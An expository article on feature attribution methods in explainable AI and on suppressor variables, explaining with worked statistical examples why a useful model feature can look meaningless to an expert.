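# Checking feature attributions against expert knowledge, and the problem of suppressor features

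## What is a feature attribution, and what could it be checked against?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by scoring the importance of each input. It is the most common tool of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that exists because the most accurate models are often too complicated to follow directly. The scores usually appear as a short ranked list or a heatmap laid over an image. Much of the method's appeal is the prospect that a doctor or an engineer can look at the scores and judge whether the model relies on sensible things.

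Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. The aim is to make good predictions on new cases, where the answer isn't yet known. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicts outcomes for critical care patients. The patient's age and the presence of a pre-existing condition are features, and the outcome, such as death, is the target. When the input is an image, each pixel is a feature.

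Attributions are either global or local. A global attribution gives a feature such as age a single score for the whole model, while a local one gives it a separate score for each patient. In a local attribution, age might count heavily for a 90-year-old and hardly at all for a 30-year-old with severe burns.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the rest stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed it for every pixel of an image with one backward pass through the network. Small changes to the pixels with the largest gradients affect the output most. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the weight.

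Gradients mislead where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the one feature responsible for the output looks almost irrelevant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The user picks a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. For each feature, the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so with a baseline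 of x = 0 the feature in the example gets the full 0.993.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, with random words deleted or random patches of the image greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights of this linear model are the attribution.

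Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. When they are applied to a model, the features are the players, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. One of its test cases is a toy sickness score based on fever and cough, which is 5 for a patient with only one of the two symptoms, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of the two changes, which is 1.

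Adding features one by one requires deciding what the model receives in place of those still missing. Sarpong and Commey describe two main options. The first replaces missing features with values from a reference group, regardless of what is already known about the patient. The second uses only values that fit the known features. The results agree in general only if the features are independent, which they rarely are in medical data.

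Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats the network's output as the total relevance to be shared. Each unit passes its share back to the units that feed it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer.

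Permutation importance is a global method. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among the patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's age, for example, and measures how much worse the predictions become without changing the model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) contrasts this with removing the feature and training again. Retraining measures how much the learning algorithm needs the feature, and the new model may predict well using a substitute.

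These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement is harmless. For example, if a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second feature. Both attributions are correct, because they explain the change in output from different starting inputs.

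### Association, with and without the other features

Two quantities are associated when knowing one changes what a person should expect of the other. A feature X has a marginal association with the target Y if the two are associated when no other features are considered, meaning that P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). For example, if older patients in a critical care unit die more often than younger ones, age has a marginal association with death. X has a conditional association with Y given other features Z if an association remains, or appears, once Z is known, meaning that P(Y | X, Z) differs from P(Y | Z).

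A feature can have a marginal association with the outcome but add no information once other features are known, and the reverse is also possible. In that unit, grey hair would very likely have a marginal association with death, because older patients are more likely both to have grey hair and to die, but it would probably add nothing among patients of exactly the same age. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end of the hallway is an example of the reverse. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, the position of one alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on. Once the position of the other is known, the position of the first determines whether the lamp is on.

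A model has all its features available at once, so a feature improves its predictions when it adds information to the others. Such a feature is conditionally associated with the target, given the other features. Much of what a clinician knows about single symptoms concerns marginal association, which ignores the other features, such as the fact that people with flu tend to have a fever. A suppressor feature has no marginal association with the target, but it has a conditional one because it cancels noise in another feature.

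### The model, the data and the expert

An attribution is open to three separate checks, and the literature has often run them together.

Checking an attribution against the model tests its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, defines this as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A common test is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Checking the attribution against the data tests whether the highlighted features are associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues formalize this as the statistical association property, which a method has if any importance it gives to a feature indicates a marginal association between that feature and the target. Checking the attribution against the expert tests its plausibility, which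 for Jacovi and Goldberg means how convincing the explanation is to people.

An attribution can easily pass one check and fail another. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", which belongs to the message header. The word was associated with the target, since it appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The attribution was probably also faithful to the model. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained, accuracy on a fresh set of web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, which suggests that the original model had relied on them. So the attribution agrees with the data and probably with the model, but anyone who knows about religion would reject "Posting"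 as evidence that a message is about atheism.

A model trained on too few patients might put weight on the bed number by chance. An attribution that highlights the bed number would then be faithful to the model, although bed numbers are not associated with survival in patients generally. Conversely, if a model ignores grey hair but a faulty method highlights it, the attribution is unfaithful to the model, even though grey hair is associated with survival in the data and a doctor may well find the attribution reasonable.

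Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They also describe a fictional heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap because they would trust the model when it was right, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works.

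For the same reason, they want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. If people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, had asked people recruited online to divide the credit in toy problems like the sickness score, and counted it in SHAP's favour that its scores agreed best with the answers. That seems fair for a rule that fits in one sentence, since the participants could understand the whole model, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

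Later work has not made faithfulness easier to judge. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps over artificial time series and asked them to predict a simulated classifier's decisions. The researchers controlled how much each heatmap overlapped with the region that determined the decision. Participants did worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because computational tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

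### The doctor and the flu

A standard example of how experts might check a model through its attributions comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who describe a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They write that a doctor can use this list to make "an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction". They reason that people usually have prior knowledge of the field and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it.

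Other developers of attribution methods proposed similar uses. Bach and colleagues say a human expert can use their heatmaps to intuitively "verify the validity of the classification decision". Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and suggested that retina specialists might use the attributions to build trust in its predictions. In their example, the highlighted pixels fall on lesions visible in the photograph.

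Some evidence supports this hope. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a known case in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the target in the training data. This error would be hard to find from predictions alone but obvious in a list of important features.

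In each of these successes, the odd feature was a flaw, and in the husky experiment the researchers had put it there. None of the students had to judge a model whose use of an odd feature was justified.

The flu example suggests two inferences, which Haufe and colleagues describe for a radiologist reading mammograms. If the software bases its diagnosis on a patch of tissue that the radiologist also considers cancerous, the radiologist will probably trust it. If the highlighted features are known to have no association with cancer, the radiologist may dismiss the model as wrong. More generally, agreement between the attribution and the expert is supposed to mean that the model is sound, and surprise is supposed to mean that it is faulty.

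An expert might infer that a model is sound when its attributions agree with expert knowledge, or faulty when they are surprising. Both inferences require the attributions to be faithful to the model, which the expert cannot tell by looking. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so a strange heatmap may be the method's fault. Even a faithful heatmap that highlights a lesion does not show what the network does with those pixels. Inferring a fault from surprise also demands a lot of the expert, who would have to recognise every feature that a sound model might reasonably use.

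## What is a suppressor variable?

The best-known case of a useful feature that an expert would probably reject comes from wartime pilot selection. Candidates took paper tests of technical ability, and their scores correlated with their navigational skill. Their scores on a test of verbal ability had almost no correlation with that skill. The psychologist Paul Horst nevertheless found that adding the verbal score improved the predictions substantially (Kim, 2019, *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*). The verbal score had a negative weight, so of two candidates with the same technical score, the formula predicted greater navigational skill for the one with the lower verbal score.

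Candidates have to read the questions on a paper test, so their scores partly reflect verbal ability. If a fluent reader and a poor reader both score 70, the poor reader probably knows more about the technical material, because weak reading lowered their score. Subtracting some of the verbal score corrects for the difference in reading ability. The distractor is the variation that the two scores share and that has nothing to do with navigation.

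Horst described such variables in 1941. He called them suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variation in other predictors, according to Tzelgov and Henik's *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991). Pandey and Elliott's *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (2010) traces the idea back to Mendershausen's "clearing variates" of 1939. Pandey and Elliott warn that researchers often discard suppressors before fitting a model because they keep only variables that pass a test of correlation with the outcome, which would have ruled out the verbal test. (Neurons and attention heads that lower a neural network's output are also called suppressors, but in a different sense.)

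### How subtraction improves a prediction

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The target z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the target plus a distractor η, so x₁ = z + η. The second feature is the distractor alone, x₂ = η. A model with only x₂ can only guess, and a model with only x₁ goes wrong when the distractor is large enough to hide the sign of z. A model with both features can compute x₁ − x₂ = z and is always right.

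Real suppressors usually measure the distractor imperfectly, and the informative feature has other noise too, so the improvement is smaller. In a linear model with two features, it depends on two correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Let r be the correlation between the informative feature, or predictor, and the target, and let rₚₛ be the correlation between the predictor and the suppressor. If the suppressor has zero correlation with the target, the best linear prediction has this correlation with the target:

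R = r / √(1 − rₚₛ²)

To see why, we can rescale all the variables to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and split the predictor into rₚₛ times the suppressor and a remainder. The first part is uncorrelated with the target, so the remainder has the same covariance with the target as the whole predictor, namely r. But the remainder's variance is only 1 − rₚₛ², so its correlation with the target is r/√(1 − rₚₛ²). R is therefore larger than r in size whenever the predictor is correlated with both the target and the suppressor.

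The weights on the rescaled features are:

- predictor: r / (1 − rₚₛ²)
- suppressor: −r · rₚₛ / (1 − rₚₛ²)

For example, suppose r = 0.44 and rₚₛ = 0.75. Then 1 − rₚₛ² is 0.4375, and its square root is about 0.661, so R is 0.44 / 0.661, or about 0.665. The weights are about 1.01 for the predictor and −0.75 for the suppressor. Adding the suppressor, which has no correlation with the target, raises R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for, from about 19% to 44%.

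The suppressor's weight is negative in this example because the suppressor and the predictor rise together. The weight can also be positive. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which the suppressor lowers the predictor, x₁ = y − x₂, so the model has to add the suppressor back with a weight of +1.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on rₚₛ. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.75 in the example above, R would rise only from 0.44 to about 0.45. But suppose two features correlate at 0.99 with each other, and one has a correlation of 0.10 with the target while the other has none. Together they give an R of about 0.71, with weights of about +5 and −5. This prediction depends on the tiny difference between two nearly identical measurements. Christensen, in *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, warns that small errors in the features can change that difference completely, so the good fit may be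 an accident of the sample. The only way he knows to find out is to collect more data. A feature can therefore look like a suppressor in one dataset by chance.

### Competing definitions

In Horst's case, the suppressor is uncorrelated with the target, which statisticians now call classical suppression. Later authors extended the term "suppressor" to features that are correlated with the target.

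A feature that correlates positively with the target can still act as a suppressor. Lubin raised the question in 1957, and Darlington and others later worked out the mathematics. A negative suppressor correlates positively with both the target and another predictor, but gets a negative weight when both features are in the model. If verbal ability helped a little with navigation but much more with the paper test, the best formula would still subtract it. *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (Allison, 2022) gives an example in which the first feature has a correlation of 0.40 with the target, the second has one of 0.20, and their correlation with each other is 0.60. The second feature gets a negative weight because its correlation with the target, 0.20, is less than 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

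In 1974, Conger added reciprocal suppression, in which both features correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other. For example, suppose exam results depend on talent and hours of study, and talented students tend to study less. Taken alone, each feature looks less useful than it is, because students with more of one tend to have less of the other. Each therefore gets a larger weight when the model includes both.

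Conger also proposed a general definition that covers all these cases. Under this definition, a suppressor is a feature that increases the weights of other features, regardless of its own weight. *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression* (Shieh, 2006) expresses the condition as an inequality. Suppression exists if at least one feature's squared weight in the full model is greater than its squared correlation with the target, with all variables rescaled as before.

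Velicer's 1978 definition is based on how much a feature improves the prediction. A feature is a suppressor if adding it to the other features raises R² by more than its squared correlation with the target, which is the R² it would have alone. Shieh sees practical advantages in this definition, partly because R² is directly interpretable as a share of variance and partly because the condition extends easily to many features.

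Velicer's condition is narrower than Conger's. It compares the gain in R² from adding a feature with that feature's squared correlation with the target. Conger's condition makes the same comparison after dividing the gain by 1 minus the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. This divisor is never greater than 1, so any case that satisfies Velicer's condition also satisfies Conger's. Allison's example satisfies only Conger's. Adding the second feature raises the first feature's weight from 0.40 to about 0.44, but together the two features explain about 16% of the target's variance, less than the 20% total of what each explains alone.

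*Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) puts these cases in a single scheme by holding each feature's correlation with the target fixed while varying the correlation between the features. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) uses the resulting regions as a common framework for the older definitions. The table gives the weights and R² at one point in each region for Allison's two features, whose correlations with the target are 0.40 and 0.20.

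| Correlation between the features | Region | Point calculated | Weights | R² | Older definitions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 to 0 | Enhancement | −0.3 | 0.51 and 0.35 | 0.27 | Reciprocal; Conger's; Velicer's |
| 0 to 0.5 | Redundancy | 0.3 | 0.37 and 0.09 | 0.17 | None |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Suppression | 0.6 | 0.44 and −0.06 | 0.16 | Negative; Conger's |
| 0.8 to 0.98 | Enhancement | 0.9 | 1.16 and −0.84 | 0.29 | Negative; Conger's; Velicer's |

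Redundancy means that two features overlap, so the second adds less than it would explain alone. When the correlation between the features is exactly 0.5, the second feature's weight is zero and it adds nothing. Above that point, its weight is negative, and the model's predictions improve as the correlation approaches its upper limit. If the second feature has no correlation with the target, the redundancy and suppression regions disappear, and any correlation between the two features, positive or negative, improves the prediction. This is Horst's case.

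In larger models, adding a feature may raise another feature's weight, but not above the weight that other feature would have alone. Tzelgov and Henik call this relative suppression. Conger noted that a variable can be a negative suppressor for one feature and a reciprocal suppressor for another in the same model. So whether a feature is a suppressor depends on the other features in the model. For example, the verbal score would probably have been useless if the technical examination had been a practical one, with nothing to read.

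Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that the older definitions partly contradict one another and that some make sense only for linear models. Their own definition is causal and also allows a suppressor to be informative by itself. Haufe and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which a suppressor has no association with the target but is statistically related to a feature that has one. Below, "suppressor" without a qualifier means this classical kind.

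### Why a known measurement links two unrelated causes

Martin and Haufe call a feature a suppressor if a path of causes and effects connects it to the target through a collider. A collider is a variable on the path with two causes, so that two arrows meet at it. In the simplest case, which Wilming and colleagues draw as a diagram, the target and the suppressor both cause the informative feature:

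target → informative feature ← suppressor

The target and the suppressor are independent, but they become associated once the value of the informative feature is known. There is less reason to think that the target caused a high value if the suppressor accounts for it than if the suppressor does not.

A confounder has the arrows the other way round. It causes both the target and another feature:

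target ← confounder → other feature

Controlling for a confounder removes an association. Age, for example, is a confounder of grey hair and death, so their association largely disappears among people of the same age. Controlling for a collider creates an association instead. A confounder is also associated with the target on its own, unlike a classical suppressor.

The causal structures in these diagrams affect how well a model generalizes to new data. Wilming and colleagues note that watermarks can act as confounders in image classification. A model that relies on a watermark may fail on new images without one. A suppressor lets the model correct a measurement, and the correction keeps working as long as the distractor affects the measurement in the same way. If the pilots' tests became easier to read, verbal ability would affect the scores less, and the old weight on it would subtract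 too much.

Kim worked out what causal structure a classical suppressor needs, assuming that the features precede the target in time. The suppressor must be associated with the predictor, and the predictor with the target, but the suppressor must not be associated with the target. This rules out a predictor that causes the target. If a higher test score itself made people better navigators, verbal ability would improve navigation by raising the score, so it would be associated with the target unless another effect cancelled this one exactly. The score and navigational skill must therefore share a hidden cause, which could be the technical aptitude that the test is supposed to measure. Wilming and colleagues' diagram needs no hidden cause, because the target itself causes the feature, as a disease causes a symptom. The informative feature is a collider in both versions.

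Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Age is then a suppressor. The example works if the disease raises blood pressure, or if something else causes both the disease and high blood pressure. If high blood pressure caused the disease, older people would have it more often, and age would no longer be a classical suppressor.

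Kim also looked for the structure in real survey data on antisocial behaviour and two types of self-esteem, genuine and narcissistic. Kim ran a search algorithm that allows for hidden causes on the correlations from three samples. In two, it found a structure that matches classical suppression, with genuine self-esteem correcting the measure of narcissism. In the third, all the variables were correlated, and the algorithm could not determine the direction of any arrow. The analysis assumed linear relationships and normally distributed variables, so it is better evidence that the structure is plausible than that it is correct.

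The hallway lamp with two switches is an example of what statisticians call an interaction, not suppression. Both switches directly affect whether the lamp is on, and the effect of each depends on the position of the other. Like a suppressor, each switch is informative only alongside another feature, but neither switch improves the prediction by removing noise from the other.

### Breakfast before a blood test

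Martin and Haufe illustrate suppression with a patient who has a blood glucose test for diabetes but ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast. They use a simplified equation for the reading:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten at breakfast, and diabetes is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. The noise is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. In this imaginary population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 g of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25 g, and the average is the same for patients with and without the disease.

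Suppose the reading is 135. After 60 g of carbohydrate, the equation gives an expected reading of 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is 26 above the first number and 14 below the second. Given the size of the noise, a reading of 135 is about 11 times as likely if the patient has diabetes as if they don't. Of every 100 patients, 15 have diabetes and 85 do not, so the odds of diabetes are 15 × 11 to 85, or 165 to 85, which is a probability of about 66%.

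After 110 g, the expected reading is 129 for a healthy patient and 169 for a diabetic one. A reading of 135 is then quite normal for a healthy patient but very low for a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes is under 0.1%. The same calculation gives the other results in the table.

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 135 |
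|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 97 | 137 | 99.6% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 66% |
| 110 g | 129 | 169 | 0.07% |
| Unknown | 109 on average | 149 on average | 37% |

Without the glucose reading, all these patients have a 15% probability of diabetes, whatever they ate for breakfast. What a patient ate gives no information about diabetes by itself, but the doctor needs to know it to interpret the reading properly.

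The best possible model for this population computes the logarithm of the odds of diabetes as 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7. The weight on carbohydrate is negative because the model subtracts breakfast's contribution to glucose, not because a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Each gram of carbohydrate accounts for 0.4 units of glucose, and the model gives each unit a weight of 0.4, so it subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per gram. Glucose has a correlation of about 0.71 with diabetes and 0.50 with carbohydrate, so by the formula for two features, including carbohydrate raises the correlation between the best linear prediction and diabetes to about 0.82.

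A doctor would not list a small breakfast as a sign of diabetes, but would ask patients to fast before the test. Fasting removes the distractor before the measurement, while the model corrects for it afterwards. Medical knowledge can therefore justify the model's use of breakfast, but the relevant knowledge is about how the test works rather than who gets diabetes.

### Suppressors and causal estimates

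Suppressors are useful for prediction, but they can worsen estimates of causal effects. Kim showed that classical suppressors have the same causal structure as instrumental variables, which researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect when hidden factors influence both the treatment and the outcome. An instrumental variable is related to the treatment and is connected to the outcome only through the treatment.

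In the pilot example, suppose the air force wants to know whether coaching candidates to score higher on the technical test would make them better navigators. The test score is the treatment, navigational skill is the outcome, and hidden aptitude influences both. Verbal ability can serve as an instrument if it affects the score and has no other connection with navigation. Analysts usually first predict the test score from verbal ability, then measure how navigational skill changes with the predicted score. Since candidates with higher verbal ability get higher scores but are no better at navigating, the analysts would conclude that a higher score does not itself improve navigation.

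If the test score has a correlation of 0.44 with navigational skill and 0.75 with verbal ability, as in the earlier calculation, the two-stage estimate of the score's effect is 0 / 0.75 = 0. An ordinary regression on the score alone gives 0.44, and adding the suppressor raises this to about 1.01. If the true effect is zero, both regression estimates are entirely bias, and the suppressor has multiplied that bias by about 2.3. The suppressor removes variation in the score that is unrelated to hidden aptitude, so the remaining variation reflects aptitude more strongly. The score therefore predicts navigational skill better but is a more misleading guide to the effect of coaching.

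Researchers in causal inference call this problem bias amplification. Kim points out that psychologists had long recommended including suppressors in regression models, and causal researchers had more recently recommended leaving instrumental variables out, but neither group had noticed that the same variable could be both. Each recommendation is reasonable for its own purpose. An air force should include the verbal score in a formula for selecting good navigators, but should not simply add it to a regression that estimates the effect of coaching.

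## How common are suppressors, and how much do they help?

A suppressor needs a strong correlation with the informative feature to improve a prediction much. With two features, a classical suppressor multiplies the informative feature's correlation with the target by 1/√(1 − rₚₛ²). The table applies this factor to an informative feature whose correlation with the target is 0.30. The last column gives the correlation with the target that an ordinary extra feature, uncorrelated with the first, would need to help as much.

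| Correlation between suppressor and informative feature (rₚₛ) | Factor | Correlation with the target rises from 0.30 to | An ordinary extra feature would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.5, like that between breakfast and glucose in the diabetes example, adds only 15%. An ordinary feature can match that if its correlation with the target is just 0.17. An analyst who wants better predictions will therefore usually gain more from another weak source of information than from a suppressor.

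The gain is also limited, because the distractor can account only for variation that the target leaves unexplained, so r² and rₚₛ² cannot add up to more than 1. If the informative feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, rₚₛ can be at most 0.44, and the factor at most 1.11. Large gains are possible only when the informative feature is a poor predictor by itself.

### The search for suppressors in psychology

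Psychologists have looked for suppressors since the 1940s, with little success. Thompson and Levine write in *Examples of Easily Explainable Suppressor Variables in Multiple Regression Research* that they seldom came across clear and valid suppression effects in many years of reading and doing such research.

Even when a suppressor is found, its effect can be tiny. *Contextualizing Statistical Suppression Within Pretest-Posttest Designs* (Farmus, 2019), a master's thesis, describes a study of employees at a German electronics company. How much people valued work in general had a correlation of 0.19 with job satisfaction and 0.02 with life satisfaction, so it was very nearly a classical suppressor. Including it strengthened the association between job satisfaction and life satisfaction by 0.01. This small gain is consistent with the formula, which gives a factor of only 1.02 for a correlation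 of 0.19.

The best-known attempt to build a suppressor is the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire for assessing mental disorders. The K scale measures defensiveness. Defensive people admit to fewer symptoms, so their clinical scale scores are too low. The K correction compensates by adding a fraction of the K score to several of those scales. The reasoning is the same as for the pilots' verbal test, except that the correction is added instead of subtracted.

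Many other questionnaires include scales to detect people who present themselves as healthier or sicker than they are. *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance* (McGrath and colleagues, 2010) reviews studies that tested these scales as suppressors or as moderators, which are variables that change how strongly a score is related to the outcome. McGrath and colleagues found only 41 such studies among about 4,000 candidates, according to *Response bias* (2010), a summary on a forensic psychology blog. They concluded that "the evidence was simply insufficient" to show that correcting for response bias improves predictions.

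That leaves open whether the corrections work. McGrath and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that dishonest answers may be rarer than clinicians believe. If so, the formula leaves little room for improvement, because a distractor that affects few people accounts for little of the variation in a clinical score. Morey's *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology* disputes the review's conclusion, arguing that considerable data support the scales of one questionnaire, the Personality Assessment Inventory. But the effect Morey finds in the research is moderation, and a scale might well help identify which patients' scores to distrust without being useful as a suppressor.

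### Suppression in the wider sense

Suppressors seem to have a better record under the wider definitions, which allow a suppressor to be associated with the target. For example, guilt and shame are reciprocal suppressors in research on aggression. People who feel more guilt tend to be less aggressive, while people who feel more shame tend to be more aggressive. The two feelings often occur together, and each one's association with aggression becomes stronger when the analysis includes both.

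Some of these effects replicate. In *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, Costello and Lilienfeld (2021) studied three samples totalling 1,487 people and found that controlling for either social or economic ideology strengthened the other's relations with authoritarianism, cognitive rigidity and two further outcomes. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* is more convincing because its researchers found reciprocal suppression in a pilot study, predicted it for five more studies and reported it in those too. More often, researchers notice suppression only afterwards. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Distinct Patterns of Treatment and Assessment Practices*, a study of youth mental health providers, three predictors became significant only when the researchers added others, and the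 researchers then ran more regressions to identify the suppressors.

In an example from Thompson and Levine, which covers 55 schools in two districts, the percentage of pupils from low-income families had a correlation of −0.57 with average mathematics scores. A code for the district correlated only −0.24 with the scores, but adding it raised R² from 0.33 to 0.63. One district had both more poverty and higher scores, so combining the districts hid much of the relation between poverty and achievement within each one. Medical data from several hospitals could contain the same pattern, with the hospital in place of the district.

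The way people are selected into a dataset can also produce suppression. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* simulates 1,000 applicants and admits the 20% with the highest sum of test score and school grades. The two measures are unrelated among the applicants but have a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone admitted with a low test score must have had high grades. The sum is a collider, and selecting on it makes each measure look less useful than it is until an analysis includes both. Hospital records may be affected similarly if doctors admit patients based on the combined severity of several symptoms.

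### Attempts to count

Farmus, Weiss and colleagues (2020), the published version of the thesis, is the closest to a survey of how often suppression occurs. They studied research that measures the same thing twice, such as anxiety before and after therapy, and checked whether including the earlier score strengthened or reversed another predictor's association with the later one. They searched more than 1,000 psychology articles to find 80 that reported enough numbers to check, and 14 of these (18%) showed suppression. They then fitted 925 models to data from a therapy trial with 58 autistic children and their parents, and found suppression in 208 (22.5%).

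None of the 925 models contained a classical suppressor, and none could have, because an earlier score is almost always correlated with a later score on the same measure. Many of the effects were small. The other predictor's weight exceeded its plain correlation by at least 0.05 in only a third of the 208 models. Farmus counted 120 of the 925 models (13%) in which the two features together explained more than the sum of what each explained alone.

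Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. When two measures are unrelated in the wider population, about a third of samples of 58 families will still show a correlation between them stronger than 0.13, positive or negative. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.6, a chance correlation of that size shifts the other predictor's weight by about 0.08. Farmus and colleagues would count this as suppression whenever it made the weight larger.

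In *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and Without Transparency*, Lenz and Sahn (2020) reanalysed observational studies from a leading political science journal and found that over 30% of the articles depended on suppression for their statistical significance. They define suppression as any increase in an estimated effect from adding control variables. None of the articles that depended on it disclosed or justified it. This is weak evidence about how often suppression occurs in the data, because researchers who try several sets of controls may publish the set that gives a significant result.

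Selection also works in the other direction, since researchers often discard suppressors before they fit a model.

No survey appears to have counted suppressors in machine-learning training data. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets", but they support this with examples rather than a count.

### Fields with strong shared noise

Psychologists usually work with scores designed to measure one thing with as little noise as possible. Machine-learning models often receive raw measurements, in which one disturbance can affect many features at once, so strong suppression is more likely.

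Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, is a good example. A blink produces a large voltage that is strongest near the eyes but reaches electrodes further back. Suppose an electrode at the back of the head picks up a brain signal that matches the target, with a standard deviation of 1, and a blink artefact with a standard deviation of 3. An electrode at the front picks up the same artefact and some unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. The back electrode's correlation is then 0.32 with the target and 0.9 with the front electrode. A linear model that uses both electrodes reaches a correlation of 0.73 with the target, although the front electrode records nothing about the target.

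The numbers in this example are invented, but the correction is routine. EEG researchers often record eye movements separately and subtract a share of that signal from the other electrodes. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, head movement and breathing disturb many blocks together. Researchers sometimes use the signal from the brain's fluid-filled cavities, which contain no neurons, to remove this noise from the other blocks. A model could learn this correction too, and a neurologist would be surprised to see it rely on a cavity. The shared noise is well established in both fields, but it is less certain whether a given electrode or block is a classical suppressor. People may blink or move differently depending on the task, and the noise then carries information about the target.

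The baseline of many medical markers depends on age or sex. Creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises when the kidneys fail, but people with more muscle also have more of it. The standard formulas for estimating kidney function therefore include age and sex. These baseline differences have been measured, but age isn't a classical suppressor here, because kidney function itself declines with age. Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example avoids this problem only because they imagine a disease unrelated to age. Real clinical suppressors probably tend to be associated with the disease to some degree, which would make them suppressors only in the wider sense.

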